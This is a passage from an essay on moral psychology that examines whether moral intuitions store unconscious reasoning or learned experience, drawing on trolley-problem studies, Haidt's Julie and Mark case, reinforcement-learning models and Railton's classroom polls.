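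The best argument that moral intuitions involve unnoticed inference is that the verdict depends on things the story leaves out. The usual description of Footbridge does not mention that the person pushing intends the man to be hit, so readers must supply this, and they do so without noticing. However, this is stronger evidence for unconscious reasoning about causes and intentions than for a set of specifically moral rules. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acts and omissions and between means and side effects also affect how people represent events in nonmoral terms, and offered evidence that these representations account for the effect on moral judgment. For example, when someone uses a harm as a means, we may see him as more fully responsible for causing it, and then condemn him by a fairly simple rule.

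Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, argues that Mikhail's research partly vindicates Ross, because it suggests that Ross described the convictions of mature moral agents fairly well. The comparison with language is less helpful for deciding whether those convictions are true. An entire village can be wrong about interracial marriage, whereas English speakers as a whole can hardly be wrong about English grammar, since the grammar depends on how they speak.

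### Principles built into the mind

Mikhail's account requires the mind to represent means and side effects and apply rules to them each time someone judges a case. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons think that principles can shape a judgment with less processing than this. They call their view morphological rationalism because they think the principles are part of the mind's standing structure, or morphology.

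A slide rule shows how this is possible. To multiply 2 by 3, you line up the start of one scale with the 2 on another and read off the number opposite the 3. You get 6 because the distances along the scales are proportional to logarithms, and adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product:

log 2 + log 3 = log (2 × 3) = log 6

The slide rule has no label stating this law, and at no point does anyone look it up. The law is embodied in the spacing of the marks. A person's mind might likewise embody the principle that you may not use people's bodies without their consent. The process would have three steps:

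1. Learning and experience leave her mind arranged so that it responds to facts about consent.
2. She hears that the young man in Transplant has refused.
3. Because of how her mind is arranged, the operation seems wrong to her. She does not bring the principle to mind, even unconsciously.

In *Illuminating Reasons*, a proposal for a book on moral experience, Horgan and Timmons add that such reasons can affect how things seem to a person while remaining in the background. Getting a joke is similar, in that you have to appreciate a good deal about the situation to find it funny, but you do not think through all of it before you laugh.

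Suppose this woman now explains that the surgeon may not operate because the man refused. In *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment*, Horgan and Timmons defend the possibility that his refusal did produce her verdict and that she is only now putting this into words. This is an attractive account of how people can give good reasons for judgments they reached without thinking. But it is hard to tell which principle someone's mind embodies. The verdict on Transplant fits a principle about consent, a principle about using people merely as a means, and the principle that killing is worse than letting die. A principle can also be built into the mind and still be false, just as a badly marked slide rule gives quick and consistent answers that are wrong.

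### Which principles people can state

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested whether people can state the principles that their verdicts follow. They examined three:

- The action principle: harm caused by an action is worse than the same harm caused by an omission.
- The intention principle: harm intended as a means is worse than the same harm foreseen as a side effect.
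- The contact principle: harm that involves touching the victim is worse than the same harm without touching.

They wrote 18 pairs of scenarios, six for each principle. The two scenarios in a pair differed only in the respect relevant to the principle. Volunteers on a website rated the main character's action on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). They analyzed ratings from 332 people, a quarter of whom had formally studied some moral philosophy. The average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicted in 17 of the 18 pairs, all except one of the contact pairs.

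The volunteers then saw up to five pairs that they had rated in line with a principle, side by side, and tried to justify the difference. An answer counted as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the scenarios that could account for the ratings. It did not have to name the principle being tested, though 95% of the sufficient answers relied on it. The researchers classified 526 answers, some of which fell into more than one category:

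| Share of answers that... | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave a sufficient justification | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| expressed uncertainty about how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| denied any moral difference between the scenarios | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| blamed a slip or assumed facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

People could usually state the action principle, so they may have reasoned from it consciously. But they may equally have worked it out afterwards with both scenarios in front of them, so Cushman and colleagues consider their method better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it. When ratings followed the intention principle, fewer than a third of the answers gave an adequate reason for them. People often noticed that contact had influenced them and were unhappy about it. One wrote of having been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming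 more passive than the man-pushing".

Many people who seemed to follow the intention principle may have had no principle to state, since anyone who rates scenarios carelessly will rate some pairs in the predicted order by luck. Such luck matters more when the real effect is small, as it was in most of the intention pairs. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating their analysis with an adjustment for effect size, and the differences between the principles remained. So it seems that people's verdicts can depend on a distinction that most of them cannot put into words.

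### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence that people judge without reasons comes from a story in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001). Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday together, decide to make love once to see what it is like. She is on the pill, and he also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer.

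Most people who hear the story say at once that this was wrong, and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception. They say the two will be hurt, though in the story neither is. Eventually many say they can't explain it but just know it is wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. When Haidt and Matthew Hersh interviewed people about sexual morality, people stuttered, laughed and were surprised that they couldn't find reasons, but did not withdraw their condemnation. Their feelings about the acts, but not how harmful they thought the acts were, predicted their verdicts.

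Haidt concluded that quick intuitions usually cause moral judgments and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards, when someone asks for a justification. In his view, people then argue like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. But he defined reasoning as having at least some conscious steps, so dumbfounding could show that people had not reasoned in this sense without showing whether they had made an unconscious inference. Cushman and colleagues similarly object that people whose verdicts follow the action principle might also be unable to explain why a harmful act is worse than a harmful omission, but that this would not show they didn't know the principle. In the same way, someone may know that she is applying the rule "siblings should not have sex" and be unable to justify it.

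Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman questioned whether people are dumbfounded at all in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that subjects tended not to believe that what the siblings did was harmless, even though the story stipulated that it was. A person who thinks the two will probably suffer for it later has a good reason to disapprove, but an interviewer who rules out that reason because it contradicts the story will record her as having none.

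This seems a good reply about Julie and Mark, but it is less convincing for some of the other stories. Haidt also describes an earlier study in which Americans and Brazilians judged acts such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most of them said that nobody was hurt, but they still usually called the acts wrong. They may have had reasons unrelated to harm, though, such as thinking the acts disrespectful.

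In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), the philosopher Peter Railton accepted that the siblings came to no harm but thought that people may be responding to the risk the two took. Julie and Mark could not have known beforehand that the night would bring them closer. Two friends who play Russian roulette for fun and survive are also unharmed, yet people can easily explain why they shouldn't have played. On this reading, people quickly sense that the siblings were reckless with something valuable but can't explain what was wrong, partly because the happy ending draws their attention away from the risk.

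Railton's reading makes sense of the verdict, but that doesn't show that the risk is what moves people. Two old friends who share a house and decide to sleep together once might be putting as much at risk as Julie and Mark, but most people would probably judge them far less harshly. If so, the risk explains at most part of the condemnation, and some of it is specifically about incest.

In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), Joshua May defends the wider claim that reasoning shapes moral judgment. He argues that people quickly and unconsciously infer what an act will lead to and how the agent was involved, and that these inferences influence verdicts much more than feelings alone do. Cecchini's *Sensitive to Reasons* (2022) counts May among several writers who have re-examined the evidence and found emotion less dominant than it had seemed. May's disagreement with Haidt is partly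 verbal, because May counts unconscious inference as reasoning and Haidt does not, but they also disagree about how much feelings alone influence moral judgment. Everyday cases seem to favour May on this second point. We judge a man who trips and knocks a woman over quite differently from a man who shoves her, and we could hardly do so without working out what each man meant to do.

### Testing whether a verdict depends on reasons

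A person's explanation of her verdict can be sincere and sensible even if she made it up afterwards. We can test whether the verdict compresses reasons by changing the case. If it does, the verdict should change when morally relevant facts change and stay the same when only irrelevant ones do. If the explanation is only a rationalisation, the verdict should stay the same even when we remove the fact used to explain it.

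The contraception in Julie and Mark's story is a test of this kind. It rules out inbreeding, and people still condemn the siblings. This doesn't show that inbreeding was not one of their reasons, because a verdict can rest on several reasons, each of which is enough alone. If the patient in Transplant consents under threat, the operation is still wrong, but this doesn't show that we were indifferent to the refusal in the original case. To show that people condemn Julie and Mark for no reason, we would have to remove every plausible reason at once and convince them that we had, which Royzman and his colleagues suggest is difficult.

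A pair of cases from Cushman and colleagues gives a cleaner test. Evan can pull a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a moving boxcar. The man's body will slow the boxcar and save five people further along the track. Dennis can pull a lever that turns the boxcar onto a side track, which is enough to save the five. As a side effect, his lever drops a man off a footbridge onto the side track, where the boxcar will hit him. In both cases, pulling the lever kills one person and saves five, but only Evan's plan depends on the man being hit.

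On average, people rated Dennis's act half a point more permissible than Evan's on the seven-point scale. If it matters morally whether a victim is used as a means, the verdicts narrowly pass this half of the test. Individual responses varied widely, so many people must have rated the two acts the same or even rated Evan's more permissible.

The other half of the test is to change something that shouldn't matter. Frank saves the five in the same way as Evan, but he pushes the man off the footbridge with his own hands instead of dropping him with a lever. It is hard to see why pushing him should be worse, and some people whose own verdicts followed the contact principle denied that it was. Yet they rated Evan's act 1.07 points more permissible than Frank's on average, about twice the difference between Evan and Dennis. So the verdicts depend on a fact that may well be relevant, but they depend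 more strongly on one that probably isn't. Some of the force of the intuition about Footbridge seems to come from the physical act of pushing.

We cannot apply this test without deciding which facts are relevant, and philosophers disagree about that. A utilitarian thinks the difference between Evan and Dennis is irrelevant too, so she would say the verdicts fail both halves of the test, while a defender of the contact principle would say they pass both. The villager's verdict on interracial marriage also changes reliably with one fact, the race of the couple, which gives no reason for the verdict. We can use the test to find out what a verdict depends on, but we then have to judge whether it should depend on that.

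### One's own reasoning and other people's

An intuition can compress reasoning that the person once did herself or reasoning that someone else did. Cecchini cites several writers who hold that a conclusion can become automatic if someone reaches it often enough. A woman who has worked through Singer's argument about famine many times may come to feel immediately that buying an expensive watch is wrong. Because she once did the reasoning herself, she can probably set it out again and check it if someone challenges her.

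Most of us did not get our intuitions about incest or theft like this. We learned them from other people, who may or may not have had reasons. Haidt's theory allows for such cases, because he thinks that people use moral reasoning mainly to influence one another's intuitions. Somebody who has never reasoned about a question can therefore have an intuition that comes from somebody else's argument. (People can also pick up intuitions from reward and punishment, in which case there may never have been an argument.)

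Someone who inherits a conclusion without the reasoning will find it hard to notice when the conclusion stops applying. Suppose that part of the original case against incest was that it produced sick children. A person who had worked this out for herself would see that reliable contraception weakens the case, and would ask what other reasons there were for the rule. If she had learned only that incest is wrong, she would have no argument to reconsider, and she might well respond to Julie and Mark just as Haidt's subjects did. She may still be right, since there could be other good reasons for the rule that she never learned. But how far she should trust her verdict depends on how well other people reasoned, much as it would if she had taken their word for it.

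Saunders (2017), in *The Necessity of Moral Reasoning*, distinguishes three things people might mean by saying that moral judgment requires reasoning:

- Reasoning directly causes every moral judgment.
- People need to reason at some point in order to develop a mature capacity for moral judgment.
- People need to reason in order to keep that capacity in good order, so that their moral outlook more or less makes sense to themselves and others.

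Experiments like Haidt's count mainly against the claim that reasoning directly causes every moral judgment. Saunders accepts that people need to reason to develop the capacity for moral judgment, partly because children have to work out how the rules they are taught apply to new situations. But he points out that this does little to show that morality is rational, because a child can reason very well about how to apply a rule that has no merit beyond her culture's approval.

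Saunders therefore puts more weight on the claim about keeping the capacity in good order. A woman who hears good arguments against her view of abortion and deliberately ignores them may gradually lose a coherent outlook, even though she reaches verdicts as quickly as before. He reports that when he teaches Switch and Footbridge, most of his students think their two verdicts at least appear to conflict. Some find a reason for treating the cases differently, and others change one of the verdicts. He admits that this is anecdotal and that a philosophy class encourages such responses. Still, whichever verdicts the students end up with, they have now done some of the reasoning themselves.

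## How experience is stored in an intuition, and when it misleads

An intuition can also store experience that nobody ever turned into an argument. Allman and Woodward (2008), in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, illustrate this with the psychologist Gary Klein's story of two nurses on a ward for premature babies. The less experienced nurse was looking after a baby who seemed stable. She had noticed that the baby was rather lethargic and that the baby's temperature had fallen but was still normal. An expert nurse thought the baby "just looked funny". The baby's skin was mottled and her belly was rounded. The expert told the doctor that the baby was in big trouble. The baby was developing sepsis, which would probably have killed her without immediate treatment.

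The expert had spent years judging whether babies were ill and then finding out from tests whether she was right. Her judgments improved, although she may never have been able to list all the signs she was using. The novice had noticed some of the same signs but had not put them together. Allman and Woodward suggest that some moral intuitions are like the expert's sense that something was wrong.

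### Learning without being able to say what one has learned

Allman and Woodward also rely on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people repeatedly choose cards from several decks and win or lose money. The bad decks contain some large wins but lose money overall, while the good decks make money despite some losses. Most players come to prefer the good decks before they can explain why. Their sweating shows an aversion to the bad decks before they consciously decide to avoid them, and some players report a gut feeling. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes, do not show this reaction. They keep choosing from the bad decks, sometimes even after they realise those decks are losing them money.

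The psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more carefully in 2004 and found that the players often knew which decks were better by the time they were choosing well. So the task is weaker evidence for unconscious learning than it first seemed. But some patients knew they were losing and carried on, which still suggests that feelings help people act on what they have learned.

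In the paper that discusses Julie and Mark, Railton holds that the emotional system is a flexible learning system that keeps updating its evaluations. His main example is an invented defence lawyer in a murder trial. The evidence is overwhelmingly on her side, but she increasingly senses that she is not reaching the jury. She drops her usual detached and meticulous style, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling was not a reflex, because it built up gradually and led her to act against her habits.

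Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, changes the ending. Suppose the prosecutor is even better attuned to the jury. He plays subtly on the jurors' racial fears while muddying the evidence, and they convict an innocent man. He has the same kind of skill as the defence lawyer and probably learned it in the same way, but learning what persuades juries is different from learning what is just.

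Allman and Woodward think such learning often carries information that people would otherwise miss, though they would agree that it is not always good. They discuss the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a captain who is about to kill twenty villagers but offers to release nineteen if Jim, a visiting explorer, kills the other one. Williams stipulates that the captain will keep his word. In real life, a man willing to murder twenty people may well break a promise, or he may want to draw Jim into further crimes. Someone who has known such men might feel very reluctant to accept the offer but be unable to list all the reasons.

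Allman and Woodward also describe a woman whose brain had been damaged at the front from an early age. She watched a film in which a concentration camp survivor remembers promising two other boys that they would stick together. When one of them began to limp, soldiers shot him, and his friends were too frightened to protest. Most people expect the survivor to feel guilt or shame, but the woman listed pain, anger and sadness. She rated the friends' behaviour as mildly acceptable, because either one person would die or three would. Allman and Woodward think she reached this verdict without noticing that the promise and the friendship mattered, and that such oversights would lead her astray in other cases, though they do not claim the verdict itself was wrong. She is only one patient, but her case illustrates how someone can reach a defensible verdict while missing much of what makes the question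 hard.

### Other people's experience

The idea that moral judgments store experience is much older than this research. Critics of utilitarianism complained that people have no time before acting to work out how an act will affect everyone's happiness. John Stuart Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people have had the whole past of the human species to learn the usual effects of different kinds of acts, and that moral rules contain what they learned. He compared relying on these rules to a sailor's use of an almanac, which has the astronomical calculations already done. Mill thought that people could still improve the rules.

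Herbert Spencer went further in a letter to Mill, part of which he reprinted in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He thought experiences of what is useful had gradually changed the nervous systems of past generations, and that their descendants had inherited the changes. A person could therefore have moral intuitions with no basis in his own experience. Biologists no longer believe people inherit the effects of experience in this way. Greene points out that natural selection can produce something similar, since an animal with an inborn fear of predators benefits from the trial and error of its ancestors. However, natural selection favours whatever helps animals leave descendants, and Greene worries this may be morally bad.

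### Two ways to learn from outcomes

In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett independently proposed that two kinds of learning produce moral judgments. In model-free learning, a person attaches values directly to actions according to how well those actions have turned out in the past. In model-based learning, she learns what leads to what and uses this to work out the best action.

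A simple rule for model-free learning is

V ← V + η(r − V)

Here V is the value a person currently attaches to an action, r is how good or bad the latest outcome was, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how fast she learns. Each time she acts, V moves some of the way towards r. Suppose that a small child has no feelings about shoving people, so V = 0, and that η = 0.2. Three times she shoves another child, and each time it ends in tears and a scolding, so r = −10:

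- First shove: 0 + 0.2(−10 − 0) = −2
- Second shove: −2 + 0.2(−10 + 2) = −3.6
- Third shove: −3.6 + 0.2(−10 + 3.6) = −4.88

The child's aversion to shoving is now −4.88, which is a very lossy compression of her experience. The number does not record the tears or the scolding, and she could not work out what had happened from it. A single shove with an outcome of −24.4 would have left her with the same value.

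Now suppose she joins a wrestling game on soft mats, where shoving does no harm and r = 0. She still has the aversion at first, and each harmless shove removes only a fifth of it. V is about −3.9 after one shove and still about −2.5 after three. If the aversion stops her from shoving anyone, she never learns that shoving is harmless here, and V stays at −4.88.

A model-based learner would store more. She would know that shoving makes people fall, that falling on a hard floor hurts them, and that hurting them is bad. When someone tells her about the mats, she can work out at once that shoving is now harmless. To be this flexible, she has to remember more and think further ahead, and she may make a mistake at any step.

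Model-free learning can still produce quite complicated behaviour. Greene describes a rat in a maze that finds cheese after turning right out of a red room. Next time, the rat feels an urge to turn right there, without representing the cheese. Reaching the red room then becomes rewarding in itself, so the rat can learn to turn left out of a blue room that leads to it, and so on back to the start of the maze.

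Experimenters can distinguish the two kinds of learning by making a reward worthless. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, take it out, let it eat until it loses interest in food, and put it back. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing the lever again, although it doesn't want the food. Model-free learning explains this, because the rat has attached the value to pressing. If it were using a model, it would expect food it didn't want and wouldn't press the lever. People do similar things. Railton (2017) says in *Moral Learning* that he flips the light switch at the top of his cellar stairs even when he is going down to replace the burnt-out bulb.

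Cushman applied this to the trolley cases. Nearly everyone has learned, from their own experience or other people's, that violently shoving someone turns out badly, but hardly anyone has learned this about throwing railway switches. The thought of pushing the man in Footbridge therefore brings up a strong aversion, which persists even when people are told that pushing him will save five others. Cushman and colleagues also found that people dislike doing things that merely look harmful, such as hammering a trouser leg that they know contains only a plastic pipe, or firing a heavy fake gun at the experimenter's face.

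Railton finds this explanation promising but doubts it is complete. A few weeks without a working bulb would break his habit of flipping the light switch. Philosophers have thought about Footbridge for decades, and most of them still feel that pushing is much more troubling than throwing the switch, which is surprising if the feeling is only a habit. He suggests that the feeling comes from a rich but largely unconscious model of people and what they do, which would mean that an immediate intuition can be model-based too.

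If the aversion to pushing the man in Footbridge is a habit that works as Cushman says, I would not expect thinking about the case to break it. Model-free values change when people experience outcomes, directly or through others, and philosophers have only read that pushing the man saves five workmen. The aversion could therefore persist for decades even if it were completely model-free.

Model-based intuitions may not be much more trustworthy. Greene accepts that some intuitions may come from unconscious models, but he points out that people can't easily adjust a model they have no conscious access to. If the rules of English changed tomorrow, sentences that followed the new rules would sound wrong to us for a long time, however well we understood the change.

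### Learning a rule from a few examples

Children would learn very slowly if they had to acquire a separate aversion to every harmful act. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), the philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues proposed that people infer general rules from a few examples, roughly as a good statistician would. Their account uses the size principle. When several examples all fit both a narrow rule and a broader one, they support the narrow rule more strongly, because it would be a coincidence for the broader rule to produce only examples of the narrow kind.

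Suppose that a child is trying to work out which of two rules the adults around her accept:

- The narrow rule is not to hurt people.
- The broad rule is not to hurt people and also not to let them get hurt when you could prevent it.

Say that ten kinds of behaviour break the narrow rule, and that the broad rule forbids these and ten more. To begin with, the child thinks the two rules equally likely. She then hears adults object to three pieces of behaviour, all of which are cases of hurting someone. If these are random examples of what the rule forbids, each had a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one:

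- Probability of the three examples under the narrow rule: (1/10)³ = 1/1,000
- Probability of the three examples under the broad rule: (1/20)³ = 1/8,000

The examples are eight times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. If she began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now be 8/9, or about 89%, confident in the narrow one. Even if she began by thinking the broad rule four times as likely, she should now think the narrow one twice as likely.

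This may explain how people come to think harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions without being taught the distinction. Nichols and colleagues found that when adults correct children in recorded speech, they nearly always object to something the child has done rather than something the child has let happen. They also taught adults made-up rules through examples, and the adults generalised much as the size principle predicts.

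The calculation assumes, however, that the adults' objections are a random sample of what their rule forbids. They may not be, since a child hitting her brother is much easier to notice than a child failing to warn him about a wet floor. If adults only ever comment on actions, each example has a probability of 1/10 under both rules, and the child should remain undecided. If she overlooks this, she will become confident of a distinction that the adults never meant to draw. Even if her inference is perfect, she has only learned which rule the adults accept, and children in the village that abhors interracial marriage could learn its rule in the same way.

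The psychologist Sydney Levine and her colleagues think that moral rules instead store the results of bargaining. On their theory, resource-rational contractualism, people try to approximate what everyone affected by a decision would agree to. Working this out properly takes far too long, so people usually rely on shortcuts and save slower methods for unusual or important cases. They might follow a familiar rule, ask what would happen if everybody did the same, or imagine how the people involved would negotiate. For example, a café's rule against jumping the queue saves customers from arguing about who goes next. But most people would let a customer go to the front to ask for a napkin, presumably because they realise nobody in the queue would mind.

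This is an appealing explanation of why people sometimes keep rules rigidly and sometimes make sensible exceptions, but its implications for Footbridge are less clear. If the six people had to agree on a policy without knowing which of them would be on the bridge, each would have a 5/6 chance of surviving if someone pushed the man and a 1/6 chance if nobody did, so they would have a strong reason to agree to pushing. But if the man knows that he is the one on the bridge, he will refuse. Whether our intuition is a good approximation therefore depends on which agreement it is supposed to approximate, and moral philosophers disagree about that.

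### Representative cases and a good trainer

Klein had spent his career studying experts with excellent intuitions, and Daniel Kahneman had spent his studying the mistakes that intuition leads to. Greene reports that when they wrote a paper together in 2009, they agreed that whether to trust an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. The expert nurse meets both conditions, because babies with sepsis tend to look alike and she has seen many of them. Someone who picks shares may have just as much practice, but the market is so unpredictable that he can learn little from it.

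Greene sets two similar conditions for moral intuitions. First, people must learn from cases that are sufficiently representative of those they will later judge. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean might manage in the Mediterranean, but probably not when ice fishing in Manitoba. Second, the feedback must reflect the values we actually hold, just as a fishing instructor has to know which fish are worth catching. This second condition is an important addition to Kahneman and Klein's. With plenty of practice, someone in a very predictable village can become excellent at judging what the neighbours will punish, even if that differs from what we value.

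Greene argues that Footbridge is not representative of the cases that shaped our intuition about it. We have learned to recoil from violence against innocent people because it nearly always has terrible consequences, but in Footbridge it has, by stipulation, the best consequences available. He thinks many other cases that philosophers use against utilitarianism have the same problem, such as a society in which slavery makes people happier on the whole. He asks whether you would spend half your life as a slave to own one for the other half. If nobody would, then a world in which slavery maximises happiness is so unlike ours that our feelings about it are little evidence.

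Allman and Woodward reach a similar conclusion about torture. In the usual "ticking bomb" case, a captured terrorist will reveal where a bomb is if and only if someone tortures him, and nobody will ever use torture again without justification. They assume for the sake of argument that real torture is an unreliable way to get the truth and that it spreads once a government allows it. If a person whose intuitions reflect these facts reacts to the bomb case as she does to real torture, we learn nothing new from the imagined case. If her reaction changes, no experience supports the new reaction.

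Allman and Woodward make the same complaint about more careful uses of imagined cases. The philosopher Frances Kamm tests whether distance matters morally by comparing two cases in which children are drowning and differ only in how far away they are. It seems to her that she has a stronger duty to save the children nearby. But in real life, we can usually help people nearby more easily and see more clearly what they need. Allman and Woodward doubt that we can switch off reactions that reflect these differences just by telling ourselves to imagine them away.

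They would rather have philosophers study real cases and listen to people who know about them. On torture, for instance, they would give more weight to the intuitions of John McCain, whose captors tortured him during the Vietnam War, than to those of Dick Cheney. This seems right about torture, but experience is clearly not enough. Slaveholders had a great deal of experience of slavery, and most thought it was fine. They learned from the profits and comforts slavery brought, and had little reason to attend to what it did to the slaves.

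Slaveholders illustrate how the social training behind an intuition can go wrong. Greene thinks our intuitions deal fairly well with conflicts between a person's interests and those of her group, because most groups teach their members not to hit, steal, lie or break promises. He thinks they deal badly with conflicts between groups. People who disagree about abortion or capital punishment have often grown up among people who rewarded opposite feelings. When two such intuitions contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, however sophisticated the learning that produced it.

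Railton largely agrees. He notes that children do not seem to have fully established implicit biases until they are about six, and that children from a stigmatised group often acquire the usual biases against their own group. They seem to be learning from how their society treats people, rather than just favouring their own kind. But he thinks people can also unlearn such biases if their experience changes. As more gay people came out, others discovered that they had been working and living alongside them, and attitudes changed remarkably fast. Greene adds that gay people had an unusual advantage because they grow up even in families that are hostile to them, whereas a racist white couple won't unexpectedly find that their own child is black. So whether this kind of learning corrects a prejudice may depend on whom people happen to meet.

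Greene concludes that consequentialism deserves more sympathy than it usually gets. A model-free thinker values actions for themselves, whereas a model-based thinker values them for what they lead to. Greene thinks consequentialism is what we get by applying model-based thinking to morality at the most basic level. I find this less convincing than his argument about unrepresentative cases, because you can use a good model to work out how to reach a goal but not to decide which goal to have. Someone could use an excellent model to ensure that she never kills anyone, even when killing one person would prevent five deaths. Greene accepts that utilitarians also need a basic judgment about what is valuable, such as that happiness is good and that more people being happy is better. He points out that this judgment is not tied to any particular type of action, so it avoids one source of error. Avoiding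 that error is an advantage, but it does not show that happiness is all that matters.

### What an act reveals about the person

Railton thinks that the verdict on Footbridge may be better founded than Greene allows. Over several years he asked the students in his ethics classes about trolley cases and had them answer anonymously on handheld devices. They gave the usual answers to Switch and Footbridge. In the version where the side track loops back towards the five, 90% still said that one should throw the switch. Railton then added three cases of his own:

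- In Bus, you are getting off a crowded bus next to a large man when a suicide bomber runs towards the closing doors. If you push the man onto the bomber, both of them will die outside. If you don't, the bomb will go off inside and kill five passengers along with the bomber. You will be safe either way.
- In Beckon, a large man is standing on the far side of a trolley track and cannot see the trolley coming. If you beckon to him, he will step onto the track and die, and his body will stop the trolley before it kills five workers.
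- In Wave, you can wave five workers off the track to safety, but another worker will see you, step onto the track and die.

He also asked students whether they would trust a friend or roommate more, less or the same if they learned that he had done what each case describes. These are the results from the most recent class, in which between 33 and 45 students answered each question:

| Case | Should do it | Should not | Would trust him more | Would trust him the same | Would trust him less |
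|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 13% | 26% | 56% | 18% |
| Wave | 87% | 13% | 20% | 68% | 13% |
| Bus | 70% | 28% | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 59% | 0% | 21% | 78% |
| Beckon | 42% | 58% | 0% | 21% | 79% |

Railton suggests that students were sensing what sort of person could bring himself to do these things. An aversion to shoving does not explain their answers, since most approved of the violent shove in Bus, and only half as many approved of beckoning as of waving, though beckoning involves no violence and looks much the same. Luring a man to his death with a friendly gesture relies on his trust, and few people with ordinary feelings could do it. When Railton asked who seemed closest in the students' imagination, 65% chose the single victim in Beckon and 58% chose him in Footbridge. In Bus, 53% chose the five passengers, perhaps because everyone in a city under attack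 faces the same threat.

The students' distrust doesn't seem to come only from thinking the act wrong. In Footbridge, 41% of them said that one should push the man, but 78% would trust someone less for doing it. If much the same students answered both questions, at least about a fifth of them approved of the act but would still trust the person less. Railton also cites studies in which people who were more willing to push scored higher on measures of psychopathy, and one in which they scored lower on altruism.

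Railton acknowledges that these polls were informal. The students saw one another's answers after each question, and the new cases differ from the old ones in many ways. The classes were also small. About 26 of 44 students rejected pushing in Footbridge, and a class of that size would split at least that unevenly about three times in ten if everyone tossed a coin to answer. The differences between cases are much larger than this split, so the contrast between Beckon and Wave is probably real, at least among his students. Greene replies that the shove in Bus may well provoke the usual aversion, which people then override because of the circumstances. He says he would feel better about letting the man fall onto the bomber than about pushing him.

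Railton got a different pattern when he asked about self-driving cars, where there is no driver whose character we might worry about. At first, only 38% of students said a car should swerve into a wall and kill its rider to save five pedestrians. Most of them had imagined themselves inside the car. After seeing this result, 57% said it should swerve, and a week later 63% did. Their first reaction changed as soon as they considered another point of view, while the difference between Switch and Footbridge has persisted through decades of argument. This fits Railton's explanation, although students who know their teacher is interested in changes of perspective may also be more willing to change their minds.

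If Railton is right, people who recoil at Footbridge are responding to something real. The students seem to sense that a person who could easily push the man is probably callous. But using the case against the principle of saving the most lives relies on the judgment that pushing him is wrong, and a callous person can still do the right thing. You might not want a surgeon who feels nothing when he cuts into people as a friend, but it may still be right for him to operate. Bioethics Today's *In Defense of Intuition* likewise objects that Railton's polls help to describe how we judge but leave open how we ought to.

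Railton answers that many moral theories do not separate acts from character so sharply. Virtue theorists ask what a good person would do, and Mill cared a great deal about which feelings and dispositions people should cultivate. It could be best for people to have dispositions that would stop them from pushing the man. Railton does not claim that this settles whether they should push him on this occasion. By the end of a recent course, 56% of his students said that they should. On his account, the intuition is good evidence about what kind of people we should want to be, but only indirect evidence about the principle that philosophers use it to refute.

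### What feedback a moral learner gets

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* raises a more general objection to Railton and to Allman and Woodward. It grants that surprisingly sophisticated learning produces our moral intuitions, but argues that philosophers who appeal to an intuition must still give reasons to trust it. Phenomenal conservatives would disagree, because they think an intuition gives some support until we find a reason to doubt it. But many people wanted the learning account because that answer didn't satisfy them, and they wanted to know whether their intuitions came from a reliable source.

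The objection seems right that we can't judge a gut feeling by the learning mechanism alone. A player who has learned to avoid the bad decks in the gambling task has a valuable gut feeling. If someone secretly swaps the decks, the feeling will lead him to the losing ones, at least for a while, even though he learned it well. To judge whether his feeling is any good, we have to know which decks he learned from and which he is choosing from now.

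The nurse could also compare her judgments with test results that did not depend on what anyone thought of the baby. There is no such test for wrongness, so moral learners mostly get their feedback from other people's distress, other people's approval or anger, and their own later feelings. They can learn quite different things from each.

Distress is informative because almost every moral theory holds that it matters whether we hurt people. Someone who humiliates a friend and sees his face fall has learned something morally relevant, and after enough such experiences she may sense that a remark is cruel before she can say why. Allman and Woodward's argument is strongest in cases like this, because they claim only that intuitions can track things like suffering and other people's intentions, which matter on any sensible view. But we get this feedback only from victims whose distress we notice.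 Most people who eat meat never see the animals die, and people living two hundred years from now cannot complain to us. We should therefore expect our intuitions to be more reliable about cruelty between friends than about factory farming or the distant future.

Approval and anger are mainly evidence of what other people think. If their views are good, we will learn good intuitions from them, but the villager who abhors interracial marriage also received plenty of approval. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, argues that research on moral learning must change to find out what nature, nurture and culture each contribute. Culture's contribution matters here because a value can spread for reasons that have little to do with whether it is good, for example because it flatters the people who teach it.

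Guilt and regret come from the same moral outlook that produced the original judgment, so they are a poor check on it. If the villager went to an interracial wedding, he might feel ashamed for weeks afterwards and take this as confirmation that going was wrong. Hutton argues that people with unreliable emotions can still form reliable moral beliefs if they learn to notice warning signs, such as unease about their own anger. This is good advice for someone whose emotions sometimes conflict with one another or with other people's, but it won't help a man who feels no unease and whose neighbours all agree with him.

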